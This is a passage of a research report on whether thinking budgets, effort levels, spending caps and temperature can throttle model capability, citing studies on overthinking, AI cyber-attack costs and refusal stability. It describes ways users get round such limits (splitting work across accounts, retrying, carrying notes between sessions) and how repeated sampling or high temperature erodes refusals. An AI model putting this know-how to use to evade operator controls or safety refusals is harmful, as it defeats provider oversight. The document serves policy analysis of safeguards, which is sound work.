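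Forced answers can be poor because the model may not have reached a conclusion yet. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) recorded a model's complete reasoning on mathematics problems, then asked the model for its current answer at many points in that reasoning. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46.

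Many of these early answers were placeholders. Mo and colleagues used two wordings to request an answer from the same unfinished reasoning. The model's two answers differed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16 percent in the final third. A model that had settled on an answer should have given it under either wording.

Even three matching answers in a row were weak evidence that the model had finished reasoning. Across 1,500 reasoning traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, the first answer it gave three times in a row was right 50.5 percent of the time, while its answer after completing the reasoning was right 90.7 percent of the time.

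Models differ in how much truncation they tolerate. In *It's Not That Simple*, Wu (2025) shortened the responses of four models on AIME. Two ordinary Qwen2.5 models started getting questions wrong once the limit was about 100 tokens below the length they needed, but the reasoning model s1 still answered some questions correctly with a third of its original response. Reasoning models often reach an answer early and then check it or solve the problem a second way, so the last part of their thinking may add little. A limit calibrated on a concise model would be too loose for one that repeats itself.

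### Whether too much thinking lowers accuracy

Some studies report that accuracy eventually falls as a model thinks for longer. If so, tightening a very loose limit might make the model more capable. However, much of the evidence comes from forcing models to continue after they have tried to stop, which a limit never does.

The largest declines in accuracy appear in *Does Thinking More always Help?* by Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025). They tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and added "Wait" each time a model tried to finish. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2 percent with its normal thinking, which averaged 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980.

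Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by treating answers as points on a line. Let d be the distance between the centre of the model's answers and the right answer, and let s be the variance of the model's answers plus that of a bell-shaped reward around the right one. The expected reward is

exp(−d² / 2s) / √(2πs)

This is highest when s equals d². If a model's answers cluster in the wrong place, somewhat more spread helps because some answers then land near the right one. Beyond s = d², extra spread pushes too many answers elsewhere. Their measurements are consistent with the idea that more thinking increases the spread. On GSM8K, the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

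The formula is only an analogy, because a numerically close answer to a mathematics question is still wrong. The early gain does give users more right answers, although Ghosal and colleagues call it an illusion because it comes from randomness.

The decline from 87.3 to 70.3 percent is weak evidence about the effect of limits, because the model normally stopped after 385 tokens and would have done so whether the limit was 2,000 or 16,000. Wu's experiments also suggest that forcing a model to continue causes its own problems. After "Wait" was added more than four times, s1 kept changing its answer to one question, so its score went up and down. For most questions, adding "Wait" changed nothing.

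Zhou and colleagues say harmful overthinking starts at about 7,000 tokens on AIME, where changes from a right answer to a wrong one begin to outnumber changes from wrong to right. But R1-32B's accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with their counts of these changes. From 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, they count 43 changes for the better and 61 for the worse on 60 problems. That should have lowered accuracy by 30 points, yet it rose by about 1 point.

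Accuracy declined only slightly at the highest token limits. R1-32B lost 0.9 percentage points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, equal to about half a problem out of 60. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, its accuracy peaked at 55.6 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1 percent at 16,000, a drop of about five questions out of 198.

To test whether forced continuation was responsible, Zhou and colleagues examined 312 long responses that R1-32B wrote without forcing. Accuracy fell with length in much the same way. But models write more on harder problems, so this comparison can't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

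Comparing several responses to the same question removes that difficulty. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), the longest of five responses was about twice as long as the shortest, but no more accurate. This still doesn't show that the extra length caused errors. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar pattern in s1-32B, and suggest that in short responses the model was often on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

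Mo and colleagues test this more directly by comparing the same reasoning at an earlier and a later point. One of their stopping rules cut the reasoning short 216 times at an answer that the model would later have abandoned. The model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer in 155 of those cases and to replace a right answer with a wrong one in only 16, or in 57 if responses that never finished also count as wrong. Stopping early therefore did much more harm than good, at least on mathematics.

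### Tasks on which longer reasoning misleads

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks designed to distract the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They varied the reasoning length by asking for a given amount in the prompt or selecting a built-in level, and separately compared responses whose length was left to the model.

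One task presents two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks how many objects there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without thinking. With long thinking, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80 percent when they were code. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70 percent on its shortest responses and 30 percent on its longest. Its accuracy did not decline this way when the prompt set the length.

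In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted grades best, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it thought longer. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades largely fixed this.

The third task was a set of logic puzzles in which clues determine where people and objects belong in a grid. Requesting more thinking had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, then recovered. When the models chose their own length, longer responses were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. As in other comparisons of natural length, the extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model that is stuck may write more.

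These effects do not extend to every task. Gema and colleagues saw no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that longer responses were more accurate on two of four benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. When the prompts included misleading passages, longer responses were less accurate on all four.

A strict limit on thinking would raise accuracy on the counting task, whereas a throttle is meant to lower it. Someone with a looser limit could get the same benefit by turning thinking off or removing the distractions.

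### Why the same limit affects tasks differently

In the earlier formula, most of the difference between tasks comes from F(b), the share of questions on which the model finishes in time. Suppose a is 80 percent and g is 30 percent. If a limit lets the model finish on 95 percent of easy questions, its accuracy on easy questions overall is 77.5 percent. If the same limit lets it finish on only 20 percent of hard questions, its accuracy on hard questions overall is 40 percent.

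Zhou and colleagues measured this difference on MATH-500, which has five difficulty levels. The best thinking length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A 2,000-token limit on thinking would barely affect the easy problems. Such a limit could be useful if dangerous tasks are also the hardest ones, but it would weaken difficult medical or engineering work just as much.

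The last part of a model's thinking is often unnecessary, even on a hard question. Mo and colleagues tested a method called DEER, which stops the thinking once the model is confident enough in a trial answer. One setting saved 28 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. A fixed limit that saved the same share of tokens would probably lower accuracy more, because it would save nothing on short responses and remove a large part of long ones. The number of tokens saved is therefore a poor measure of how much ability a limit removes.

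A limit also affects tasks unevenly when one request contains several. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The prompt stated the budget and each question's point value. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used far fewer tokens on the later ones, and the point values made little difference.

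The share of questions that received substantial work from the five models the researchers ran themselves fell from 80 percent in 5-question exams to 40 percent in 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23 percent of the questions in the longest exams. So if a user combines several tasks in one request, a limit mainly affects the last tasks. The user can protect the most important task by putting it first, or send each task separately with its own limit.

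### Where the limit is close to monotone

For open-weight reasoning models with 32 to 38 billion parameters, accuracy on hard questions rises fairly steadily as the limit increases from about 2,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens. R1-32B gained 14 points on GPQA Diamond over that range. From 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, it gained 16 points on AIME, and Skywork gained 7.5 points on MMMU. Measured accuracy keeps falling as the limit drops below 2,000 tokens, but users may be able to recover some of the loss by having the model answer without thinking. Above 10,000 tokens, accuracy changes little.

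On easy questions, the useful range ends much earlier, at around 1,000 tokens. As with temperature, an operator would have to remeasure the curve for each release and each kind of task.

Even within this range, a user can get around the limit in several ways. The simplest is to ask the model to work through the problem in its answer, where the limit doesn't apply. To prevent that, the operator would also have to cap total output, which would stop users from getting long documents or programs.

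Users can also spread more tokens across several short attempts. Ghosal and colleagues divided a budget of 16,000 tokens among independent attempts on GSM8K and took the most common answer. Their smallest model scored about 10 points higher than with a single normal attempt. But voting may not replace long reasoning on harder problems. On AIME, voting among up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored lower than s1-32B with long thinking, although s1-32B also had extra training.

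Another option is to retry until the model happens to finish within the limit. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with s1-32B on AIME, and accuracy was higher at tighter limits, probably because the responses that fit were those that had gone well from the start. The method also took many attempts, averaging 655 per question at a limit of 3,500 tokens.

A user with a long problem could ask for partial results and paste them into a new request, which would have its own allowance of thinking tokens. This should work worst when the model has to consider many connected ideas at once.

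## Effort levels and limits on spending

A thinking budget cuts off a model's reasoning at a set limit, while a lower effort level leaves the model to choose where to do less. Lowering the effort level reduces ability by very different amounts in different models, and a new model at a low level can outperform an older one at its highest. A hard cap on a user's spending is stricter. It can stop long tasks, such as breaking into a company network, but only if the operator sets it very low and prevents people from splitting the work across several accounts.

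### What an effort level changes

A model set to low effort makes a shorter attempt from the start, so it is less likely to answer from unfinished reasoning than one stopped by a thinking budget. Anthropic says that Claude at low effort can skip thinking on simple problems but still thinks about sufficiently difficult ones, though less than at higher levels.

Effort also affects how a model uses tools. At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer calls, combine several operations into one, and start work without describing a plan. In long agent jobs, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. The visible answer may not show this. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of replies, so a low-effort answer can look as complete as a high-effort one.

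In a course for users, Anthropic explains that lowering effort cuts the time a model spends planning, exploring options and verifying its work, and leaves its judgement, reasoning ability and pattern recognition intact. That suits a customer who wants to save money, but it is a weakness if the setting is meant to limit what the model can do, because users can restore much of the missing work. They can ask for a plan in one request, the work in a second, and a list of errors in a third. Anthropic recommends explicit checklists for tasks with several parts when Claude Opus 4.7 runs at low effort.

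### Models and effort levels on one scale

Comparing effort levels across models requires a common scale. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) built one in *GIM* from 820 original problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one problem, the task is to identify which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, and the model should detect that ZIP codes did not exist until 1963.

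GIM treats each combination of a model and a thinking level as a separate test-taker with its own ability. Leaving out a small correction for how lenient each grader is, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here p is the expected score on a problem, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The unit of θ is the logit. If a is 1, a gain of one logit raises the expected score from 50 percent to 73 percent.

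The models that benefited most from extra thinking gained between 0.6 and 0.9 logits from Low to High.

| Model | Gain from Low to High, in logits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 |

These differences are substantial, given that the whole leaderboard of 22 models spans about three logits. Patel and colleagues compare the gains to the gap between two frontier models. An operator who restricted Claude Opus 4.6 to Low would lose roughly as much capability as one who switched to a weaker model. Turning thinking off can have a larger effect. Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 without thinking and 0.17 at Medium.

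The highest effort levels can add almost nothing to a model's performance. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits from High to X-High, well within the margin of error, so withdrawing X-High would have had no detectable effect. The ordinary GPT-5.4 had a lower raw average at X-High than at High, but only because 2.3 percent of its X-High attempts failed for technical reasons. When Patel and colleagues treated those failures as missing data, X-High scored higher than High. An operator who used raw averages to check an effort limit could mistake technical failures for a loss of ability.

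The gains also depended on the kind of problem. From Low to Medium effort, they were largest on spatial and intuitive problems (0.42 logits), followed by quantitative and procedural ones (0.37). The gain on problems about following constraints was 0.17. From Medium to High, the gain was largest on logical reasoning (0.26), while the gain on spatial problems fell to about 0.12. Extra thinking helped least on tasks that rely on knowledge or retrieval. A ceiling on effort would therefore probably reduce a model's ability to work out a new exploit more than its ability to recall facts about a toxin.

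Patel and colleagues gave each model a problem in one message and graded one reply. They did not test users who compensate for low effort with checklists or follow-up questions, so a determined user would probably face a smaller gap than the one they measured.

### Effort levels on current models

GIM's published comparisons of effort levels cover models older than the GPT-6 series and Claude Opus 5.5. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) compares effort levels for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on three sets of professional tasks. Noeri sells specialised models that compete with both, but it has no obvious reason to distort the differences between each model's effort levels. The table gives the average score for PRBench and the share of tasks passed in full for the other two sets.

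| Benchmark and model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law), Opus 5.5 | 52.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 55.4% | – |
| PRBench, GPT-6.2 Sol | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% | 40.2% | – |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations), Opus 5.5 | 29.1% | – | 31.8% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-6.2 Sol | 16.9% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Harvey LAB (legal work), Opus 5.5 | 16.3% | 18.0% | 18.5% | – | – |
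| Harvey LAB, GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.0% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% | – |

Scores never fall as effort rises, but the size of the effect varies widely. Lowering effort from xhigh to low reduced Opus 5.5's score on PRBench by about 6 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol's successes on Harvey LAB by about 61 percent. Several of the smaller differences between effort levels could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about one point on PRBench and up to nearly four on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

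Noeri also reports the cost of each task. For Opus 5.5 on Harvey LAB, the average cost of a success is about $14 at low effort ($2.35 per task divided by a success rate of 0.163) and $35 at high. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, it is 25 cents at low and $1.08 at max. A user restricted to low effort who had a verifier and kept trying would therefore pay less per success than one who always chose the top level. But these are averages over many tasks, and the model may never solve some tasks at low effort, however often the user tries.

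Removing only the top effort levels would have an even smaller effect. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Fable 5.2 already achieves most of its gain in capability at `high`, and that `max` often adds only a little over `xhigh` at a higher cost. To weaken such a model noticeably, an operator would also have to remove `high`, the default for ordinary customers.

### Why "low" is not a fixed level of ability

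An effort level describes how much work a particular model does, so its meaning depends on the model. In Noeri's tests, Opus 5.5 at low effort beat GPT-6.2 Sol at xhigh on all three benchmarks, although both were current in November 2026.

The same happens between generations from one developer. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh, and that Claude Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high. Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers upgrading, but OpenAI's measurements follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

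Developers also change what the levels do, and which one is the default, from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking from Claude Sonnet 5 at the same level, and Anthropic advises customers to test each level again before they switch. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium where earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so a program that doesn't specify a level runs one level lower when it moves to Opus 5.5.

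An operator who restricted the public to low effort would therefore only delay access to an ability. If the gap between low and high effort is 0.8 logits and the next model is 0.8 logits stronger at every level, the public gets today's high-effort ability with the next release. The operator could respond by lowering the limit further, but a lower setting may not exist. OpenAI offers nothing below low on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

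Published benchmark scores don't help much with choosing a restriction. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra are its highest scores across all effort levels. That is a sensible way to report what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the model scores at low effort.

### How success rises with the token budget

A cap on the total tokens, money or time for a task doesn't depend on how a model interprets an effort label. The best evidence on the effects of such caps comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, which measured how success on hacking tasks changes with the token budget.

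*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Runs this long exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so AISI used a tool that compresses the earlier history. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

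Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(B) = S₀ + g · log₂(B / B₀)

S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, S₀ is the rate at a starting budget of B₀, and g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which makes g about 5.4 percentage points. A cap of 25 million tokens would lower the success rate from 30 percent to about 25 percent. Halving it to 15 percent would require a cap of about 7 million.

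This curve is much more gradual than the collapse at high temperatures, so an operator could aim for an intermediate level of ability. However, a moderate cap has only a moderate effect, and users can offset some of it by retrying. In the example, an attempt capped at 2 million tokens succeeds one time in 20, which averages 40 million tokens per success. The average is at most 57 million with a 10-million cap and at most 167 million with a 50-million cap, because failed runs continue to the limit. AISI found a similar pattern in real tests on hard tasks, where the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. A cap on each attempt can therefore leave the cost of a success unchanged, or even lower it, if the user can start again.

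Retries help less when a task requires a minimum number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* plots the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need. As a rough guide, a task that would take a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Individual tasks vary considerably around this trend.

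The Last Ones, a long task in AISI's collection, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI tested models on it in April 2026 with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

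A cap's effect is clearest in the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably. AISI estimates that the strongest models succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it is 50 million. If each halving of the budget within that range has the same proportional effect, it shortens the tasks by about a third.

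A fixed token cap becomes less effective as models improve. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens in its routine tests, and acknowledges that this artificially lowers success rates. Even so, the length of task that models could complete within the limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, models under the same cap would go from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks in about 13 months.

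More tokens do not help in every field. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25 percent on two software benchmarks, but on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. It also notes that METR's results may not show continued gains on all software tasks. A token cap could therefore limit hacking but have little effect on dangerous advice that fits in one reply.

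### How low a cap would have to be

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, shows how much money a serious attack now takes. It covers a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the following costs.

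| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A cap of $168 per run would have stopped only about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts. If each new run had an even chance of finishing within the cap, an attacker would need two runs on average, costing at most $336. Five runs would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success for at most $840. To stop every run, the cap would have to be below roughly $50, the approximate cost of the fastest run.

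The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what the public can do. There were also no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. Real defenders might force an attacker to start over several times, but ten times the median cost would still be $1,680, which is little money for someone who expects to profit from breaking into a company.

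A limit of $50 per task would not affect most ordinary work. The most expensive setting in Noeri's legal tests cost $6.40 per task. But the limit would interrupt large projects. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, $50 would buy one million output tokens and no input. Anthropic recommends xhigh effort for coding and agent work that runs for over half an hour and has a token budget in the millions.

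The provider also can't easily tell where one task ends and another begins. It sees requests from accounts, and a user can stop a job and resume it under a different description. To enforce the limit, the provider would have to apply it to everything an account spends over some period. Under a cap of $50 a month, a law firm could run seven of the legal tasks at high effort each month.

### The case for a hard cap

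Users can respond to a high temperature, a thinking budget or a low effort level by making more attempts. A cap on an account's total spending also limits those attempts, because retries, voting and checking all count toward the cap.

The provider can enforce such a cap on its own servers, and a prompt can't override it. As with other ceilings, lowering it never gives a user more ability. It also affects the longest tasks first, which is useful if the worst misuse takes long, autonomous work. Most people who ask short questions would never notice it.

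A cap could also help other safeguards, because an attacker who must split a job among many accounts or wait for allowances to renew leaves more traces and gives the provider more time to notice. OpenAI has improved how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra handle context from other conversations, and it expanded the context that its monitoring covers for users it considers high-risk. A cap is more useful if monitoring can connect the pieces of a divided job.

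### Falling prices and divided work

The cost of any given ability is falling quickly, so a fixed spending cap allows more ability over time unless the operator keeps lowering it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that it has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

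| Annual fall in price | Cost of the $168 attack after one year | Time until it costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $34 | 9 months |
| 10 times | $17 | 6 months |
| 13 times | $13 | 6 months |

None of these estimates covers hacking, where prices could fall faster or slower. Results from the two models that solved Zero Energy suggest that hacking prices can fall quickly, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 60 percent lower than its predecessor's. An operator could lower the cap at the same rate as prices, and honest users could still afford the same tasks. But the operator would need to know how fast the price of the dangerous task was falling, and customers who wanted to use the better models for larger projects could go to a competitor.

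A fall in the price per token doesn't weaken a cap on tokens, though a new model that needs fewer tokens for the same work can do more under the same cap. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set.

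Time limits have a different weakness, because users can pay for speed. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price. The fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a four-hour limit would have stopped it. A similar run in fast mode might finish within the limit if the model's own processing took up most of the original run's time.

The most direct way around a cap is to divide the work among accounts. Four accounts with $50 each can pay for a $168 attack if each can continue where the last one stopped. Long agent runs already do something similar. In AISI's 50-million-token tests, the model repeatedly continued from a compressed history of its earlier work. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over when its context window fills up. A user could save such notes and give them to a new account. In a network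 attack, much of the progress also exists outside the conversation, as stolen passwords, working tools and access to machines.

Each handover would waste some tokens and might lose useful details. A provider can make dividing the work harder by verifying identities and payment methods, or by linking accounts that work on the same target. The cap's effectiveness then depends on how well the provider can identify its users, which is a separate problem from controlling the model.

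No provider can cap an open-weight model running on the user's own hardware, and renting one can be very cheap. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's estimates for a network-attack run of 100 million tokens: about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models completed the attack, and open-weight models still trail the frontier in hacking. AISI found that the gap was smaller than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind, but it cautions that this doesn't show whether they will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since.

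## What the settings do to harmful output

Decoding settings can affect whether a model agrees to do a task, as well as how well it does it. A higher temperature makes refusals less consistent. Less thinking makes some models refuse harmful requests more often and others less often.

### Willingness and competence

The help that someone gets from harmful requests depends on the model's willingness and its competence. Researchers measure willingness as the compliance rate. Competence is how useful the answer is once the model gives one. If w is the compliance rate and c is the share of compliant answers that are good enough to use, the share of harmful requests that yield usable help is

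H = w × c

An operator wants a throttle to lower c. If it also raises w, H can rise or fall. Suppose a model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, and 80 percent of those answers are usable. The operator raises the temperature, which disrupts some refusals and increases the compliance rate to 8 percent. The higher temperature also makes the answers worse, and long answers degrade more than short ones because token errors compound.

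| | Compliance rate | Usable answers | Requests that yield usable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original temperature | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Higher temperature, long answers | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Higher temperature, short answers | 8% | 75% | 6.0% |

In this example, the higher temperature cuts usable help with long tasks by more than half but increases usable help with short tasks by half.

Few safety tests measure c. Most tests use a second model as a judge to classify each response as a refusal or not. Gibberish is neither a refusal nor help, so a judge that checks only for refusals will count it as unsafe, while one that checks for help will count it as safe. Two tests could therefore report opposite effects of temperature from the same responses.

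### How consistently models refuse

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much refusals depend on chance and temperature. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompts came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and stated each request plainly. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or full compliance.

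The label changed at least once across the 20 configurations for 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model. The table also shows how often it changed among the five responses at a single temperature.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
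| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Larsen also calculated a stability index for each prompt, which is the share of responses that carry the prompt's most common label:

S = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

N is the number of responses, and each n is the number with that label. The average index at a single temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at 1.0. Temperature affects stability, but even at 1.0 about 19 in 20 responses agreed with the usual decision.

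Some labels changed because the judge sometimes labeled identical text differently, even at temperature 0, where repeated runs can still differ slightly. This accounts for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed for Qwen2.5 7B. Many other changes were between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share of prompts with a change falls from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

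Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89 percent of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 percent of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable.

Decisions were least stable at temperature 1.0, but compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0 percent. The average at the other three temperatures was about 7 percent, calculated from Larsen's totals. Larsen suggests that responses at 1.0 may have been less coherent, and so less likely to address the request, without the model being any safer. If so, the higher temperature made the model less competent, and the judge recorded this as less willingness to comply.

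A low compliance rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps asking, since a model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of answering it at least once in 20 tries. In practice, the risk is concentrated in a minority of requests. In Larsen's data, the model complied at least once in 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13 percent. For those, the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two. In the other 87 percent, the model never fully complied in 20 tries.

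An operator who tested each prompt only once would miss much of this variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common label among five responses for 98.7 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0.

### Studies in which harmful output rose with temperature

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that a higher temperature increased harmful output. Their training method, PreSafe, teaches a reasoning model to decide, before it starts thinking, whether to refuse. They applied it to two small models based on DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then varied temperature, top-p and top-k.

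The harmful prompts came from two sets. StrongReject contains 313 requests that violate common content policies, and the prompts from WildJailbreak are adversarial, designed to get past a model's safety training. Harmful output generally rose as any of the three settings made sampling more random. Temperature had the largest effect, and on WildJailbreak the rate of harmful output climbed steeply at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects that were still visible at very high values.

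An earlier study of reasoning models, *SafeChain* (2025), found a similar pattern. The safety score of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model fell from 30 percent to below 20 percent as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k had no significant effect. Temperature may have little effect at lower values. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7 on six models and found no significant difference in refusals. Research from 2023 had already shown that changing decoding settings alone could increase harmful output from open models.

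Larsen's study and the PreSafe tests differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Larsen used plain requests, most of which the models refused every time. The adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak probably bring a model's odds of refusing closer to even, so a small change in those odds affects more responses.

PreSafe models are supposed to refuse immediately, before any thinking. If random sampling starts them thinking instead, they may return to the behaviour of the original R1 models, which comply with most of these prompts when they think.

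The choice of judge may affect the results as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in the PreSafe tests of decoding settings. When they compared four judges against the majority opinion, GPT-4o-mini caught 97.8 percent of harmful responses, but 23 percent of the responses it flagged were not harmful. It might have counted some rambling text as harmful, whereas Larsen's compliance label required a direct answer to the request.

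Neither study measured how useful the harmful answers were, so neither shows what happened to H. The largest model in their temperature tests had 12 billion parameters, so an operator of a much larger model could not tell from these results whether a higher temperature would increase or reduce compliance.

### Refusals at a temperature of two

High temperatures reduce refusals less than they reduce accuracy, at least if a rule discards the least likely tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models, on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful and the rest harmless. They recorded which prompts each model refused with greedy decoding, then drew ten responses to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0.

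At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9 percent of the responses to these refused prompts were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0 percent for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9 percent for Gemma-4-12B on the JailbreakBench set.

This protection was considerably weaker when each prompt was tried ten times. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused prompts received at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1 percent chance of not being refused on each attempt, the figure would be 57 percent. The measured figures are lower partly because some of the responses that replaced refusals were incoherent. They are probably also lower because the failures were concentrated in certain prompts, as in Larsen's study.

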